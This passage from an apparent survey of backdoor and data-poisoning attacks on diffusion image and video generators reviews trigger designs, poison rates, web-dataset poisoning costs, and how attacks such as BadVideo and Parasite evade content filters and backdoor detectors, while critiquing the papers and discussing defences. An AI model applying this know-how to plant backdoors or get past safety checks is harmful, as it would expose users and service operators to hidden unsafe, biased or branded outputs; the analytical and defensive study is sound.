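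The attacker teaches this distinction with cover samples, which are clean images whose captions contain only one part of the trigger. They serve the same purpose as the near misses in BadT2I and the fragments in SemBD, but need no change to the loss. Without them, the synonym alone activated the backdoor 80.1% of the time and the sentence structure alone 86.6%. With three cover samples of each kind for every poisoned one, these rates fell to 1.9% and 4.7%.

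The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 3,300 clean images, 50 poisoned ones and 300 cover samples. Human judges found the target in 97.2% of triggered images on average, and an unsafe-content filter flagged none of the poisoned training images. Three people looked through 200 pairs and spotted none of the 50 poisoned ones. The poisoned images were 1.4% of the training set, but the attacker also has to supply the cover samples, and together they make up almost 10%.

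The high success rate is surprising given how little the images change. Unlike Nightshade, which limits the visible difference and lets the features move as far as they can, this attack limits the features, so that no value in the latent may shift by more than 0.10. Typical values in a Stable Diffusion latent are around 1 or larger. The poisoned latent therefore stays close to the original picture's, and a denoiser trained on it should mostly learn to draw that picture. It's unclear why it would draw the target instead, so the result needs independent confirmation, preferably on a newer model.

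Adding moderate random noise to the images also reduced the attack's success to nearly zero, but left them visibly grainy. If the backdoor depends on such small shifts, milder processing that developers already apply, such as resizing and compression, would be worth testing too.

### Getting poison into a web-scale dataset

The attacks differ in how much data they need and in which part of a training pipeline could stop them.

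| Attack | Poison used | Training tested | What activates the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightshade | 50 to about 100 images per concept | Mainly continued training of large models | An ordinary word |
| SilentBadDiffusion | 0.20% of the dataset | Fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion | A combination of phrases |
| BiBadDiff (Pan and colleagues) | 1% to 20% of the dataset | Small datasets of 10 to 15 classes | An ordinary caption |
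| Clean-label attack (CVPR 2026) | 50 images and 300 cover samples, with 3,300 clean images | Fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | A synonym in an unusual sentence structure |

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that an outsider can place a useful number of images in a large dataset, which had long been unclear. Public datasets such as LAION are lists of web addresses and captions, and everyone who uses a list downloads the images again. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. The paper estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M in 2022 for 60 dollars. That is about 40,000 images, several hundred times as many as Nightshade needed for one concept.

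By the same arithmetic, a rate of 0.20% would mean 800,000 images. But this probably overstates what SilentBadDiffusion would need, because the phrases in its trigger are rare and few clean images would counteract the poisoned ones. Nobody has shown how the number of poisoned images needed grows between a small fine-tune and a first training run on hundreds of millions of images.

Wang and colleagues mention buying expired addresses in their scenario, and assume that the attacker can also modify the captions. The attacker can't modify them in a fixed list, because it already contains the captions and only the pictures come from the web. An attacker can choose addresses whose captions mention a car and put Nightshade images there, or put the wrong objects there as Pan and colleagues did. To insert a list of special phrases or an unusual sentence structure, they would have to publish new pages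 and wait for somebody to collect them.

An attacker who buys old addresses bypasses any checks made when the list was compiled, because the original pictures passed them. Developers can prevent this by storing a hash, a short fingerprint of each file, in the list and rejecting any download that doesn't match. This also rejects pictures that their owners have merely resized or recompressed, so developers have to accept a smaller dataset.

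Developers' own filters run after the download, so they apply to all four attacks. Machine-written captions, which Esser and colleagues used for half of their training examples, would affect each attack differently. A captioning model would describe Pan and colleagues' mislabelled pictures correctly, and would be unlikely to reproduce the synonym and sentence structure of the CVPR attack. It might describe SilentBadDiffusion's elements in other words, which would weaken their link to the trigger. But it would probably describe a Nightshade image of a car as a car, just as a person would, so the poisoned pair would stay intact. The new caption could even help the attack by adding the word "car" to poisoned images whose original captions didn't contain it.

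Small fine-tunes are easier to poison than large models. Someone who collects a few thousand pictures from the web, or downloads a ready-made dataset from a sharing site, may use the captions unchanged and train on them many times. An attacker who publishes a ready-made dataset can also write every caption and choose the poison rate, which removes two of the main obstacles to web-scale poisoning.

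## Triggers in input images, retrieved examples and video generators

Many generators take inputs besides noise and a prompt, such as a photograph to redraw, a sketch whose outlines they follow, or example pictures retrieved from a database. Any of these inputs can contain a trigger. An attacker can access an input picture more easily than the starting noise, as with the inpainting attacks on BadDiffusion models.

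### A target hidden in the input picture

In image-to-image generation, the sampler adds noise to an input picture up to some step $t$ and denoises from there, so the result keeps part of the original. A setting called strength determines how much noise it adds. At a strength of 0.2 the result keeps most of the picture, and at 1 it keeps almost none.

*Parasite* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) hides a trigger in the input image using steganography, which conceals one message inside another. The trigger is a hidden copy of the target itself, so the attacker can choose new targets after publishing the model. Most other image triggers only make the model produce a target it memorised in training.

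To hide a target $y$ in a picture $x$, the attacker uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns:

$$x' = \text{IDCT}\big(\text{DCT}(x)+\lambda f(x,y)\big)$$

The function $f$ encodes the target as small changes to some of these waves, $\lambda$ sets the size of the changes, and IDCT turns the result back into pixels. In training, the denoiser receives noisy versions of $x'$. The correct answer for these examples, slightly rearranged, is

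$$\epsilon_y = \epsilon + \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,(x'-y)$$

Putting $\epsilon_y$ into the formula for the finished image gives $\hat x_0 = y$, so the denoiser learns to treat the difference between the input picture and the hidden target as more noise to remove. For pictures without a hidden target, it still learns to predict the usual noise $\epsilon$.

Chen and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Realistic Vision 4.0, with 20,000 generated pictures as clean data. With a hat as the fixed target, the success rate was 99.1% on the first model and 98.4% on the second. With Chinese characters, the rates were 98.1% and 99.5% for characters used in training, and 97.6% and 98.1% for new ones. Without a trigger, the FID was at most 0.2 points worse than the clean model's. A poison rate of 5% was enough, and so was a single pass through the data. However,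 Chen and colleagues don't explain how they judged success.

They also claim that attackers can generate any output they want, but all their custom targets were digits, letters or characters. The hidden lines already contain the shape of such a target, so the model only has to make that shape visible. A new photograph would be much harder to reconstruct from a faint signal.

The attack worked best at $\lambda = 0.05$, where the hidden target was hard to see. At 0.25, the target's shape was obvious. At 0.01, the model's ordinary images became much worse, probably because clean and poisoned inputs were too similar. Some of VillanDiffusion's caption triggers failed for the same reason.

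The target's visibility also depended on the strength setting. The target was clear at 0.2, blended into the background at 0.4 and 0.6, and disappeared above 0.8. On the DDPM schedule, the input picture's weight $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ falls from 0.81 one fifth of the way through to 0.04 at four fifths, so the noise obscures a faint signal. A user who asks for a thorough redrawing is therefore unlikely to activate the backdoor.

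Elijah and TERD detected none of the Parasite models. This is unsurprising, because both methods search for a fixed pattern in the starting noise, and Parasite's custom targets have no fixed pattern. The result confirms that defences that search the starting noise don't cover triggers in input images. A method designed to find hidden pictures might detect more of them.

### Backdoors in ControlNet

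ControlNet is an add-on that lets users control an image's composition. It takes a control image, such as an edge map or a pose, and adds its own features to those of a frozen denoiser. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) planted a backdoor in a ControlNet using the ordinary diffusion loss. They put a small logo in the corner of a photograph, ran an edge detector on the result, and paired the edge map with a fixed explicit picture. The ControlNet learned to produce that picture whenever the logo's outline appeared in the control image, whatever the prompt.

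Each training run used 1,000 images, so a poison rate of 1% meant ten poisoned pairs. An output counted as a success only if a classifier labeled it explicit and CLIP scored it as similar to the target image.

| Training images | Base model | ASR at 1% poison | ASR at 5% | ASR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
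| CelebA-HQ faces | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| CelebA-HQ faces | Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

Lapid and Dubin conclude that a 1% poison rate gives over 90% success, but one of the four settings reached only 64%. In another setting, success fell from 98% to 74% when they added more poison. With 100 test images, that drop is too large to come from random variation in which images were chosen, so results probably vary a lot between training runs.

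The logo can be faint. It was almost invisible up to 30% of full strength, and in three of the four settings the attack reached its full effect at 40%. The edge detector helps the attacker by turning a faint outline into a clear line. However, users may also notice a logo in the edge map that they would miss in the photograph.

Users can also lower the ControlNet's weight, which sets how strongly it influences the image. The backdoor practically never activated at weights below 0.4, and in most settings it worked fully from 0.7. The number of sampling steps made little difference.

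Lapid and Dubin describe an attacker who only supplies training data, but they expect victims to download a finished ControlNet, of which Hugging Face hosts more than 1,100. An attacker who publishes the model can choose the poison rate. The evidence that the backdoored model still works normally on clean inputs is weaker than the evidence that the attack succeeds. Lapid and Dubin report that clean outputs look like those of an unpoisoned model, but their quality measurements only compare models trained with 1%, 5% and 10% poisoned data with each other. They tested no defences.

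### Image editors and double triggers

Instruction-based editors take a picture and an instruction such as "Make it in snow". Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanEdit*, built a backdoor that activates only when the picture contains a white patch of 16 by 16 pixels and the instruction contains an exclamation mark. The two triggers are less likely to appear together by accident than one alone, and a defender who tests only one input won't find the backdoor.

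When they trained on examples with both triggers, the model learned to respond to the exclamation mark and ignored the patch. The paper's abstract describes the image trigger as dominant, but its experiments show the opposite. They attribute the imbalance to the text trigger's larger gradients, and rescale the gradients to correct it. The table shows the attack success rate on InstructPix2Pix, one of the four editors they tested.

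| Trigger present | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Patch only | 0% | 0% |
| Exclamation mark only | 96% | 0% |
| Both | 96% | 99% |

The published method doesn't fully explain this result. It divides the text gradient by the ratio $\rho$ of the two gradients' sizes and multiplies the image gradient by $\rho$. If the sizes are 10 and 1, they become 1 and 10, which reverses the imbalance instead of removing it. Both gradients also come from losses that train the model to produce the target when only one trigger is present, so the backdoor should respond to either trigger alone. To make it require both, an attacker would normally add training examples that pair a single trigger with a normal edit, like the near misses in BadT2I.

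Across the four editors, the attack succeeded 95% to 100% of the time when the target was a fixed picture and 95% to 98% when it was a black-and-white style. At most 4% of clean inputs produced the target. A classifier with just over 90% accuracy judged the results, so differences of a few points mean little. Compressing the images to 60% quality left the success rate above 85%.

Guo and colleagues also tested TIJO, a defence that reconstructs text and image triggers together. Its AUROC was between 0.11 and 0.41, worse than guessing, and they conclude that it fails. But an AUROC of 0.11 means that TIJO usually rated clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Reversing the ranking would raise that AUROC to 0.89, so TIJO may be detecting a real difference between clean and backdoored models.

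*Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (2025) replaces the easily seen white patch with a hidden watermark. It uses ready-made watermarking networks to hide the mark in a picture and trains the editor to produce the target when the mark is present. The paper reports that the trigger is especially robust to JPEG compression and to erasing parts of the picture, which is plausible because such marks generally have to survive copying and editing.

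### Poisoned examples in a database

A retrieval-augmented generator looks up pictures related to the prompt and uses them as extra guidance. In the Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Model (RDM), a retriever turns the prompt into a CLIP vector and finds the $k$ pictures in a database whose vectors are closest to it. The denoiser receives the prompt's vector and those of the $k$ pictures. Someone who controls which pictures the retriever returns can influence the output without changing the denoiser.

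BadRDM, which Fang, Sui and colleagues described in 2025, plants a backdoor by altering the retriever and the database. The attacker adds pictures of the target to the database and trains the retriever to place prompts containing the trigger close to them. The generator is unchanged, so searching its weights would not reveal the backdoor.

*Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* (2026) presents a rival attack, JOB, which changes only the database. JOB uses reinforcement learning to find a trigger phrase, trying combinations of words and keeping those that retrieve the poisoned pictures, produce the target and read fluently. The paper compares the two attacks on text-to-image generation with RDM, using 20 captions as targets and two samplers.

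| Attack | Poisoned pictures retrieved | Target generated | FID without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.2 to 16.3 |
| BadRDM | 70% | 38% to 40% | 18.8 to 18.9 |
| JOB | 74% to 78% | 53% to 57% | 17.1 to 17.7 |

BadRDM's retriever usually returns the poisoned pictures, but the target appears in the output only a little more than half as often as they are retrieved. The prompt still describes something else, so the denoiser has to combine conflicting inputs. These figures come from a paper proposing a competing method, so they may understate BadRDM's performance in its own setting.

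JOB needs very few pictures. In tests with 15 target classes, the attackers added four pictures per class to a database of 50,000. That is 0.008% of the database for each class and 0.12% in total, though the paper reports less than 0.1%. The attack worked best when the system retrieved four pictures, the number planted per class. Retrieving more brought in unrelated pictures that diluted the effect, so it might be an easy partial defence.

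Some of JOB's success may not depend on the poisoned database. The learned triggers were "centered by a glowing mountain" for a volcano and "with vivid orange black stripes" for a tiger. A clean generator might well draw something similar from these phrases, so the relevant comparison is between JOB's results and those from the same prompts with an unpoisoned database.

### A message spread over time

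A prompt for a video leaves even more open than a prompt for a picture. "A man loads strawberries into a car" doesn't specify what is on the billboards behind him or how the scene changes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BadVideo*, use this freedom to add a target while keeping the scene the user asked for. The trigger is in the prompt, as in BadT2I, but the target can extend over many frames. They describe three kinds of target:

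- A split message puts parts of an offensive word in different frames, so that viewers only get the whole word by watching the video.
- A changing object, such as a billboard with political content, gradually turns into an insult.
- A changing style makes an ordinary scene slowly become disturbing.

In their scenario, a customer hands a video model to an outside company for fine-tuning, and the company is the attacker. For each poisoned video, a language model writes one prompt for the first frame and another for the last. An image generator draws the first frame and edits it into the last, and a video model fills in the frames between them. Making 200 videos cost about six dollars in computing time, excluding the fine-tuning.

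Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LaVie and Open-Sora 1.2 for 200 epochs on 1,000 videos, with a poison rate of 20%. LaVie has 3 billion parameters and uses convolutions, while Open-Sora 1.2 is a transformer with 1.1 billion parameters that samples by rectified flow. A multimodal language model checked all frames of the generated videos for the target, and volunteers watched a sample of 100. The last column shows how often a language model judged that the video still contained what the prompt described.

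| Model | Target | ASR, language model | ASR, people | Prompt's content preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie | None (clean fine-tune) | 0% | 0% | 78.5% |
| LaVie | Split message | 84.3% | 92.3% | 74.2% |
| LaVie | Changing object | 86.5% | 91.6% | 72.8% |
| LaVie | Changing style | 88.2% | 90.2% | 76.4% |
| Open-Sora | None (clean fine-tune) | 0% | 0% | 89.6% |
| Open-Sora | Split message | 80.5% | 79.5% | 72.6% |
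| Open-Sora | Changing object | 81.6% | 83.3% | 71.0% |
| Open-Sora | Changing style | 96.4% | 93.5% | 74.9% |

LaVie loses little of the requested content to the backdoor, but Open-Sora loses 15 to 19 percentage points. The Open-Sora results are also relevant beyond video because they show that poisoned fine-tuning can plant a text trigger in a rectified-flow transformer. After further fine-tuning on clean videos, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the model Wang and colleagues tested.

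Content filters often check frames one at a time. Wang and colleagues say that OpenAI's video generator Sora, for example, checks one frame per second. Two dedicated safety models, Omni-Moderation and Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision, flagged none of the backdoored videos. GPT-4o flagged 12%, and 52% when its instructions warned that harmful content might unfold over time. The 52% rate required 16 frames per video, and it fell to 25% with eight frames and 2% with one. Checking 16 frames took 12.6 seconds per video, compared with 2.8 seconds for one frame.

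These detection rates are much lower than the 80% to 96% that a language model reached when measuring the attack's success, probably because that model was told which target to look for, whereas a filter has to recognise any harmful message. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Flagging anything the prompt didn't mention doesn't work, because every video contains such details. When Wang and colleagues tried this, they flagged 18% of backdoored videos and 22% of clean ones.

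Generators that build an image token by token, without diffusion, don't start from noise, so a trigger can't be placed there. But they can take prompts and input images, and training on poisoned pairs doesn't depend on diffusion, so both kinds of input would still need checking for triggers.

A detector that checks only the prompt can't find Parasite's hidden pictures or a logo in a ControlNet edge map, because the prompt is normal in both cases. It might catch the exclamation mark in TrojanEdit or the text trigger in BadVideo, but it is less likely to catch JOB's triggers, because they are fluent English phrases and the poison is in the database. A system that accepts pictures or retrieves examples needs to check them separately, and a video generator needs a filter that checks the frames together.

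## What backdoored generators are made to produce: unsafe content, bias and advertising

Most backdoor experiments use harmless targets such as a hat or a chessboard, because these are easy to recognise in the output. A real attacker would want to gain something from the target. In SilentBadDiffusion, the attacker gains grounds for a copyright lawsuit, but researchers more often discuss unsafe content, bias and advertising. Biased or branded pictures are harder to notice than explicit ones, because they can contain everything the user asked for, so the user has no reason to complain.

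### Unsafe content

An attacker who wants to shock users or discredit the company that runs a generator would choose a trigger that innocent users might type, harming both. Another attacker might want to obtain forbidden pictures from a hosted service, and would keep the trigger secret. This second attacker wouldn't need a backdoor on their own computer, where they could fine-tune an open model to produce the pictures directly.

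Citing earlier work, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* that a poisoned model can reliably produce harmful or explicit images. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, name EvilEdit as an attack that produces unsafe content. Lapid and Dubin's ControlNet backdoor, the clean-label attack from CVPR 2026 and BadVideo also had unsafe target outputs.

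Wei and colleagues describe prompt filters and safety checkers as two widely used controls that don't change the model's weights. A prompt filter offers little protection against a backdoor because the prompt that triggers it can be harmless. A safety checker is better suited because it examines the finished image, regardless of what caused it.

The evidence on how well output filters work is mixed. Lapid and Dubin counted an output as a success when an explicit-content classifier flagged it, so a filter using the same classifier would have blocked every success. The two dedicated safety models tested on BadVideo caught none of its videos. The clean-label attack got past a filter, but that filter checked only the poisoned training images, so the result doesn't show whether it would have caught the generated ones. None of the three tests measures how many triggered images a working image service's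 filter would block.

Users would notice most unsafe images immediately, so if the trigger were a common phrase, complaints would probably soon lead the company to withdraw the model. A rare trigger could stay hidden for much longer, but few people would activate it by accident.

### Bias tied to two ordinary words

A biased image can influence people without anyone noticing the bias. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) suggest that backdoors that bias images could be used for political propaganda, misinformation, racial stereotyping and covert advertising. The people harmed include the user who typed the prompt, the group that the images misrepresent and the audience that sees them.

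Some backdoors use a trigger that combines two ordinary words, such as "president" and "writing". When a prompt contains both, the backdoored model tends to draw a bald president wearing a red tie. The picture still fits the prompt, because the prompt doesn't specify the president's hair or clothing.

Naseh and colleagues make the training data by having GPT-4 write short prompts that contain both trigger words, then expand them into detailed prompts for the image service Midjourney that include the bias. They pair each resulting picture with a caption that doesn't mention the bias, and discard any pair with a CLIP similarity below 0.3, the threshold used to filter the public LAION-400M dataset. The training set also contains unbiased pictures for each trigger word alone, which train the model to produce the bias only when both words appear.

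The attack used 400 poisoned pictures and 400 clean ones for each trigger word. Midjourney charged two to three cents per generation, and about 80% of the pictures passed the CLIP filter, so 400 usable ones cost $10 to $15. GPT-4 added $2.80, for a total of $12.80 to $17.80. This estimate covers only the poisoned pictures and excludes fine-tuning, which the victim pays for if the attacker only supplies data.

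The main test used 6,000 images per case, generated from 300 varied prompts. A vision-language model checked each image for the bias. The first three cases used SDXL, and the others used Stable Diffusion 2. The last column gives the average for prompts that contain only one of the two trigger words.

| Trigger words | Bias | Both words: clean model | Both words: backdoored | One word: clean, backdoored |
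|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 4.4%, 9.8% |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | 43.9% | 68.8% | 27.6%, 36.2% |
| professor, cinematic | Woman | 8.6% | 68.5% | 15.3%, 48.8% |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% | 19.9%, 21.7% |
| doctor, reading | Dark skin | 18.2% | 80.8% | 13.2%, 32.6% |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% | 6.6%, 9.9% |

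The paper's abstract reports an increase of four to eight times. That range fits most cases, but the share of old people rose by a factor of only 1.6 because the clean model already drew them often. With one simple prompt per case and 1,000 random seeds, the success rates were higher, from 74% to 100%. The vision-language model seems to be a reliable judge, since in a check on 500 images it agreed with human judges on 97.6% of images for the racial bias and 90.4% for the top hat.

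The bias rate was still well above the clean model's when Naseh and colleagues mixed the poisoned pictures into a dataset of 200,000, where they made up 0.2%. Fine-tuning a backdoored model on up to 50,000 clean images lowered the rate but didn't return it to normal.

The backdoor hardly changed how well images matched their prompts. The CLIP scores of triggered images, typically around 20, differed from the clean model's by at most 0.1. Naseh and colleagues treat this as a sign that users won't notice the bias, since people mainly check whether a picture shows what they asked for. That is plausible, but CLIP scores don't measure what users notice. They also point out that a bias rate near 100% would attract attention, so an attacker may prefer a moderate one.

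They argue that a defender would need a long search to find the right pair of words. With 1,000 candidate nouns and 1,000 candidate verbs and adjectives, there are a million pairs. However, there may be a shortcut, because a single trigger word more than tripled the average share of female professors and more than doubled that of dark-skinned doctors (last column of the table). In such cases a defender could test the 2,000 single words first and then combine the suspicious ones, though this would probably fail for the yellow wall.

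### A mood added to every prompt

*Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a bias that has no fixed visual form. A "negative" bias might give one person a serious expression, change another's posture or make a landscape gloomier. In the paper's scenario, a service tries to influence some groups of customers over time by showing them gloomier pictures than it shows others.

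The attack adds a small module after the text encoder and leaves the rest of the generator unchanged. To build it, a language model writes 200 neutral prompts about people and then rewrites each by adding adjectives that express the bias. If $v_i$ is the encoding of a neutral prompt and $v_i^{\text{bias}}$ the encoding of its rewritten version, the average difference gives a direction:

$$d=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(v_i^{\text{bias}}-v_i\big)$$

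Adding $d$ to the encoding of any prompt already biases the picture, but the same shift is too strong for some prompts and too weak for others. A small network $s$ therefore scales the components of $d$ to suit the prompt:

$$v'=v+s(v)\odot d$$

The denoiser receives $v'$ instead of $v$. Rewriting only the adjectives keeps the sentence structure the same, so $d$ mostly captures the mood.

Huang and colleagues tested the module on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 1,000 captions about people. A vision-language model compared each altered picture with the original. It judged 80.2% of the pictures with the negative bias to be more negative and 12.8% to be more positive. Of the pictures with the positive bias, it judged 83.7% to be more positive and 14.6% to be more negative. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, stayed almost the same.

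The paper compares these results with a baseline in which the judge rated only 14.4% of pictures more negative. But that baseline seems to compare each picture with an exact copy of itself, since its reported similarity is 1.0000. Any visible change, whatever its mood, would reduce the number of "same" verdicts. The gap between negative and positive verdicts is more informative, and by that measure the attack still works well on Stable Diffusion 2.1. It is less convincing on Flux, where positive verdicts also rose, from 21.2% to 34.4%, and about 65% were negative.

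In a human study, 24 people each compared 20 pairs of pictures. When asked which picture was more likely to contain an implanted bias, they chose the altered one 35.8% of the time and the original 35.7% of the time, and were otherwise unsure. When asked which was more negative, they chose the altered picture 67.3% of the time and the original only 8.9%. They could see the change in mood but didn't recognise it as tampering. An ordinary user, with no original for comparison, would find this even harder. The study doesn't show that such pictures change anyone's opinions, which is the harm Huang and colleagues worry about.

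Adding the adjectives directly to the user's prompt produced the negative mood more often, in 89.1% of pictures, but also changed the pictures more. In the human study of this method, 57.5% of answers picked the altered picture as the one with an implanted bias, and 22.5% picked the original.

Two existing methods for removing bias had little effect. One reduced the share of negative pictures only to 78.2%. The other left it at 79.6%, but that figure means little because the pictures no longer matched their prompts (the CLIP score fell from 0.364 to 0.139). Both methods work on individual words or tokens, but this bias affects the encoding of the whole prompt.

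This attack has no trigger in the usual sense, because the module changes every prompt. If a service turns the module on only for certain internet addresses, the address acts as the trigger, but the condition is in ordinary program code. Someone with access to the whole system could find the extra module by comparing the system with the original, but a customer could not.

### Why bias is harder to call an attack

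Bias can be shown only by counting many pictures and comparing the count with a baseline. A single picture of an old Chinese person eating is not evidence of bias, because the clean SDXL also produced an old person 43.9% of the time. By contrast, if a prompt asks for a dog and the model produces a cat, that one picture is enough to show that something is wrong.

Counting images works well once an auditor knows what to look for. Ten pictures of a doctor reading from Naseh and colleagues' backdoored model would show about eight dark-skinned doctors, compared with two from the clean model. About two dozen pictures would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result for the shift from 43.9% to 68.8% old people. Choosing the prompts and the attribute to count is difficult. *AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) proposes an automated framework for finding and reducing biases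 of this kind.

Clean models are also a poor standard of fairness. Huang and colleagues cite research that found both DALL-E and Stable Diffusion tend to draw men, to a degree that varies by occupation. They also cite an analysis in which over 80% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of detainees showed dark-skinned people, although people of colour make up less than half of US prisoners. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) assumes that every pre-trained model has some bias from its data, labels or design. It tests its bias measures on models with brand backdoors because the backdoors make the bias extreme.

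A high bias rate therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted the bias. Fine-tuning a model on portraits, with no intent to bias it, could change the age or sex of the people it draws just as much. Such a change isn't necessarily harmful, either. The clean model drew only 8.6% of "cinematic" professors as women, and some people would consider a higher share an improvement. Naseh and colleagues note that their method could also correct biases.

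These cases are attacks because someone chose the change, concealed it and, in most of them, tied it to a trigger. Only the trigger can be tested from the outside. If the share of dark-skinned doctors jumps when the doctors are shown reading but not when they are shown doing something else, an ordinary imbalance in the training data is a less likely explanation, though still possible. Wei and colleagues' survey lists backdoors under safety and bias under fairness, and a planted bias belongs under both.

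### Brands attached to common words

A company could pay for a backdoor that puts its brand in other people's pictures. In *BAGM*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) imagine a fast-food chain that pays the maker of an image generator to add its branding whenever someone asks for a burger. Users would get undisclosed advertising in pictures they believe are neutral, and competing brands would lose exposure.

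Vice and colleagues tied "burger" to McDonald's, "coffee" to Starbucks and "drink" to Coca-Cola. They collected 1,376 branded photographs and used 250 per brand for training. BAGM comprises three separate attacks at different depths:

- The surface attack changes the tokenizer's output, for example by inserting the brand's tokens next to "coffee". It changes no weights.
- The shallow attack fine-tunes the text encoder on the branded photographs.
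- The deep attack fine-tunes the denoiser on them.

They tested each attack on three generators, using everyday captions as prompts. The first figure in the table is the share of pictures that CLIP assigned to the brand when choosing among the brand, the plain product and anything else. The second is the share for which an automatic captioning model named the brand in its caption. The clean model's CLIP rate is calculated from the increases reported in the paper.

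| Generator | Clean model, CLIP only | Surface | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 14% | 47%, 12% | 88%, 39% | 76%, 25% |
| Kandinsky | 17% | 70%, 20% | 69%, 25% | 60%, 29% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 22% | 88%, 34% | 71%, 17% | 67%, 8% |

The two measures differ so much that the true success rate is unclear. CLIP may label any red can "Coca-Cola", while a captioning model may describe a Starbucks cup as "a cup of coffee". The share of images in which a person would find a readable logo is probably between the two measurements.

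The pictures usually still showed what the user wanted. CLIP classified between 87% and 99% of them as either the product or the brand. On prompts without a trigger, CLIP's average confidence changed by at most 0.04. A user would see the logo but might not find it suspicious, because photographs of coffee often include a branded cup.

Vice and colleagues think that people with enough technical knowledge could easily detect the surface attack, because it is a rule in the software. The other two attacks are harder to find because they leave no rule in the code. The surface attack also needs a brand that the model can already draw, as its success on DeepFloyd-IF suggests.

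### Logos that need no trigger

Jang and colleagues' Silent Branding attack makes a model put a logo into the pictures it generates, whatever the prompt. The attacker adds the logo to the images in an attractive dataset and shares the dataset online, and other people then train their models on it. The idea came from an experiment in which Jang and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on pictures containing the same toy in many places, with captions that never mentioned the toy. The toy then appeared in every picture they generated from ordinary prompts.

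Jang and colleagues automate the poisoning. They first teach SDXL the logo with DreamBooth. They then add a little noise to an image from the dataset and have the model redraw it with a prompt for a pasted logo, repeating this until the logo appears. A detector locates the logo, and an inpainting model adds it to the original image at the same spot, matching the image's style. A final pass sharpens the details, and the captions stay the same.

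The experiments tested eight invented logos on 3,000 images from a Midjourney dataset and on 78 tarot cards. An automatic detector checked for the logo in 100 images generated from new prompts that didn't mention it.

| Share of training images with the logo | Logo in output, Midjourney data | Logo in output, tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

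Human judges and GPT-4o each confirmed the logo in 85% of the pictures where the detector had found it. If that rate holds throughout, the 45.0% falls to about 38%. The detector may also have missed some logos, since the judges didn't check the pictures where it found none. Text alignment and style hardly changed, and the attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux.

Jang and colleagues tested whether someone preparing a dataset would notice the poisoned images. They showed people 25 poisoned images mixed with 25 originals, one at a time, after telling them that an attacker might have manipulated some of the images. The participants rejected few of the poisoned images, even though all 25 contained the same logo, but they easily spotted logos that had been pasted on. GPT-4o rejected the poisoned images only slightly more often than it wrongly rejected originals. It did better when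 it was given several images at once, because it could then detect the repeated logo. Once it had found the logo, it kept finding it in later images.

The logo can also spread to other models. When Jang and colleagues trained a second model on pictures from a poisoned model, the second model also drew the logo. If the first model drew the logo in a high share of its pictures, so did the second.

Jang and colleagues contrast their attack, Silent Branding, with backdoors, which they say require access to the model's weights or sampling process. Access is a poor criterion, because poisoned data can also plant a backdoor. A better reason to exclude Silent Branding is that it has no trigger, and Chou and colleagues' conditions of utility and specificity can't be applied without one.

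A defender who searches for a hidden trigger would find nothing, but anyone who generates enough pictures will get some with the logo. If the logo appears in 45% of pictures, the chance that ten pictures contain no logo is about 0.3%. At 10.5%, it is about a third. Viewers may still not notice a small logo on a backpack.

With a trigger, the attack needs far fewer poisoned images. When Jang and colleagues added "4K, high quality" to the captions of the poisoned images, a poison rate of 5% put the logo into 45.5% of pictures, about as many as poisoning the whole dataset did without a trigger. Putting the logo only on images of backpacks gave 48.5% at the same poison rate. Both versions are backdoors, but their trigger words are so common that many users would activate them.

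### Documented cases

A search up to October 2026 found no documented case of a malicious backdoor in a publicly shared image model. Truong and colleagues warn that open platforms such as Hugging Face make it easier to spread manipulated models, but they describe a risk rather than a documented case. The poisoned add-ons that Chen and colleagues uploaded to Civitai and LibLib were private tests by researchers.

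The lack of findings is only weak evidence that no such models exist. The attacker may be the only person who ever uses a secret trigger, and hosting sites rely mainly on preview images that the uploader chooses. To document a case, someone would have to find the trigger, show that it repeatedly produces the target and rule out an innocent cause. Ruling out an innocent cause would be fairly easy for an explicit picture tied to a meaningless word. It would be harder for a Starbucks cup in a picture of coffee, because the training photographs may have contained many Starbucks cups, and excluding that explanation would probably require the training data or a clean copy of the model.

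## How success is measured and why classifier measures do not carry over

An image classifier outputs a label, so testing a backdoored classifier comes down to counting. The tester adds the trigger $g$ to $n$ images and counts how often the classifier $f$ returns the attacker's label $y_a$:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i\oplus g)=y_a\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to interpret the output. Utility is also measured by counting, as the share of clean images that the classifier labels correctly.

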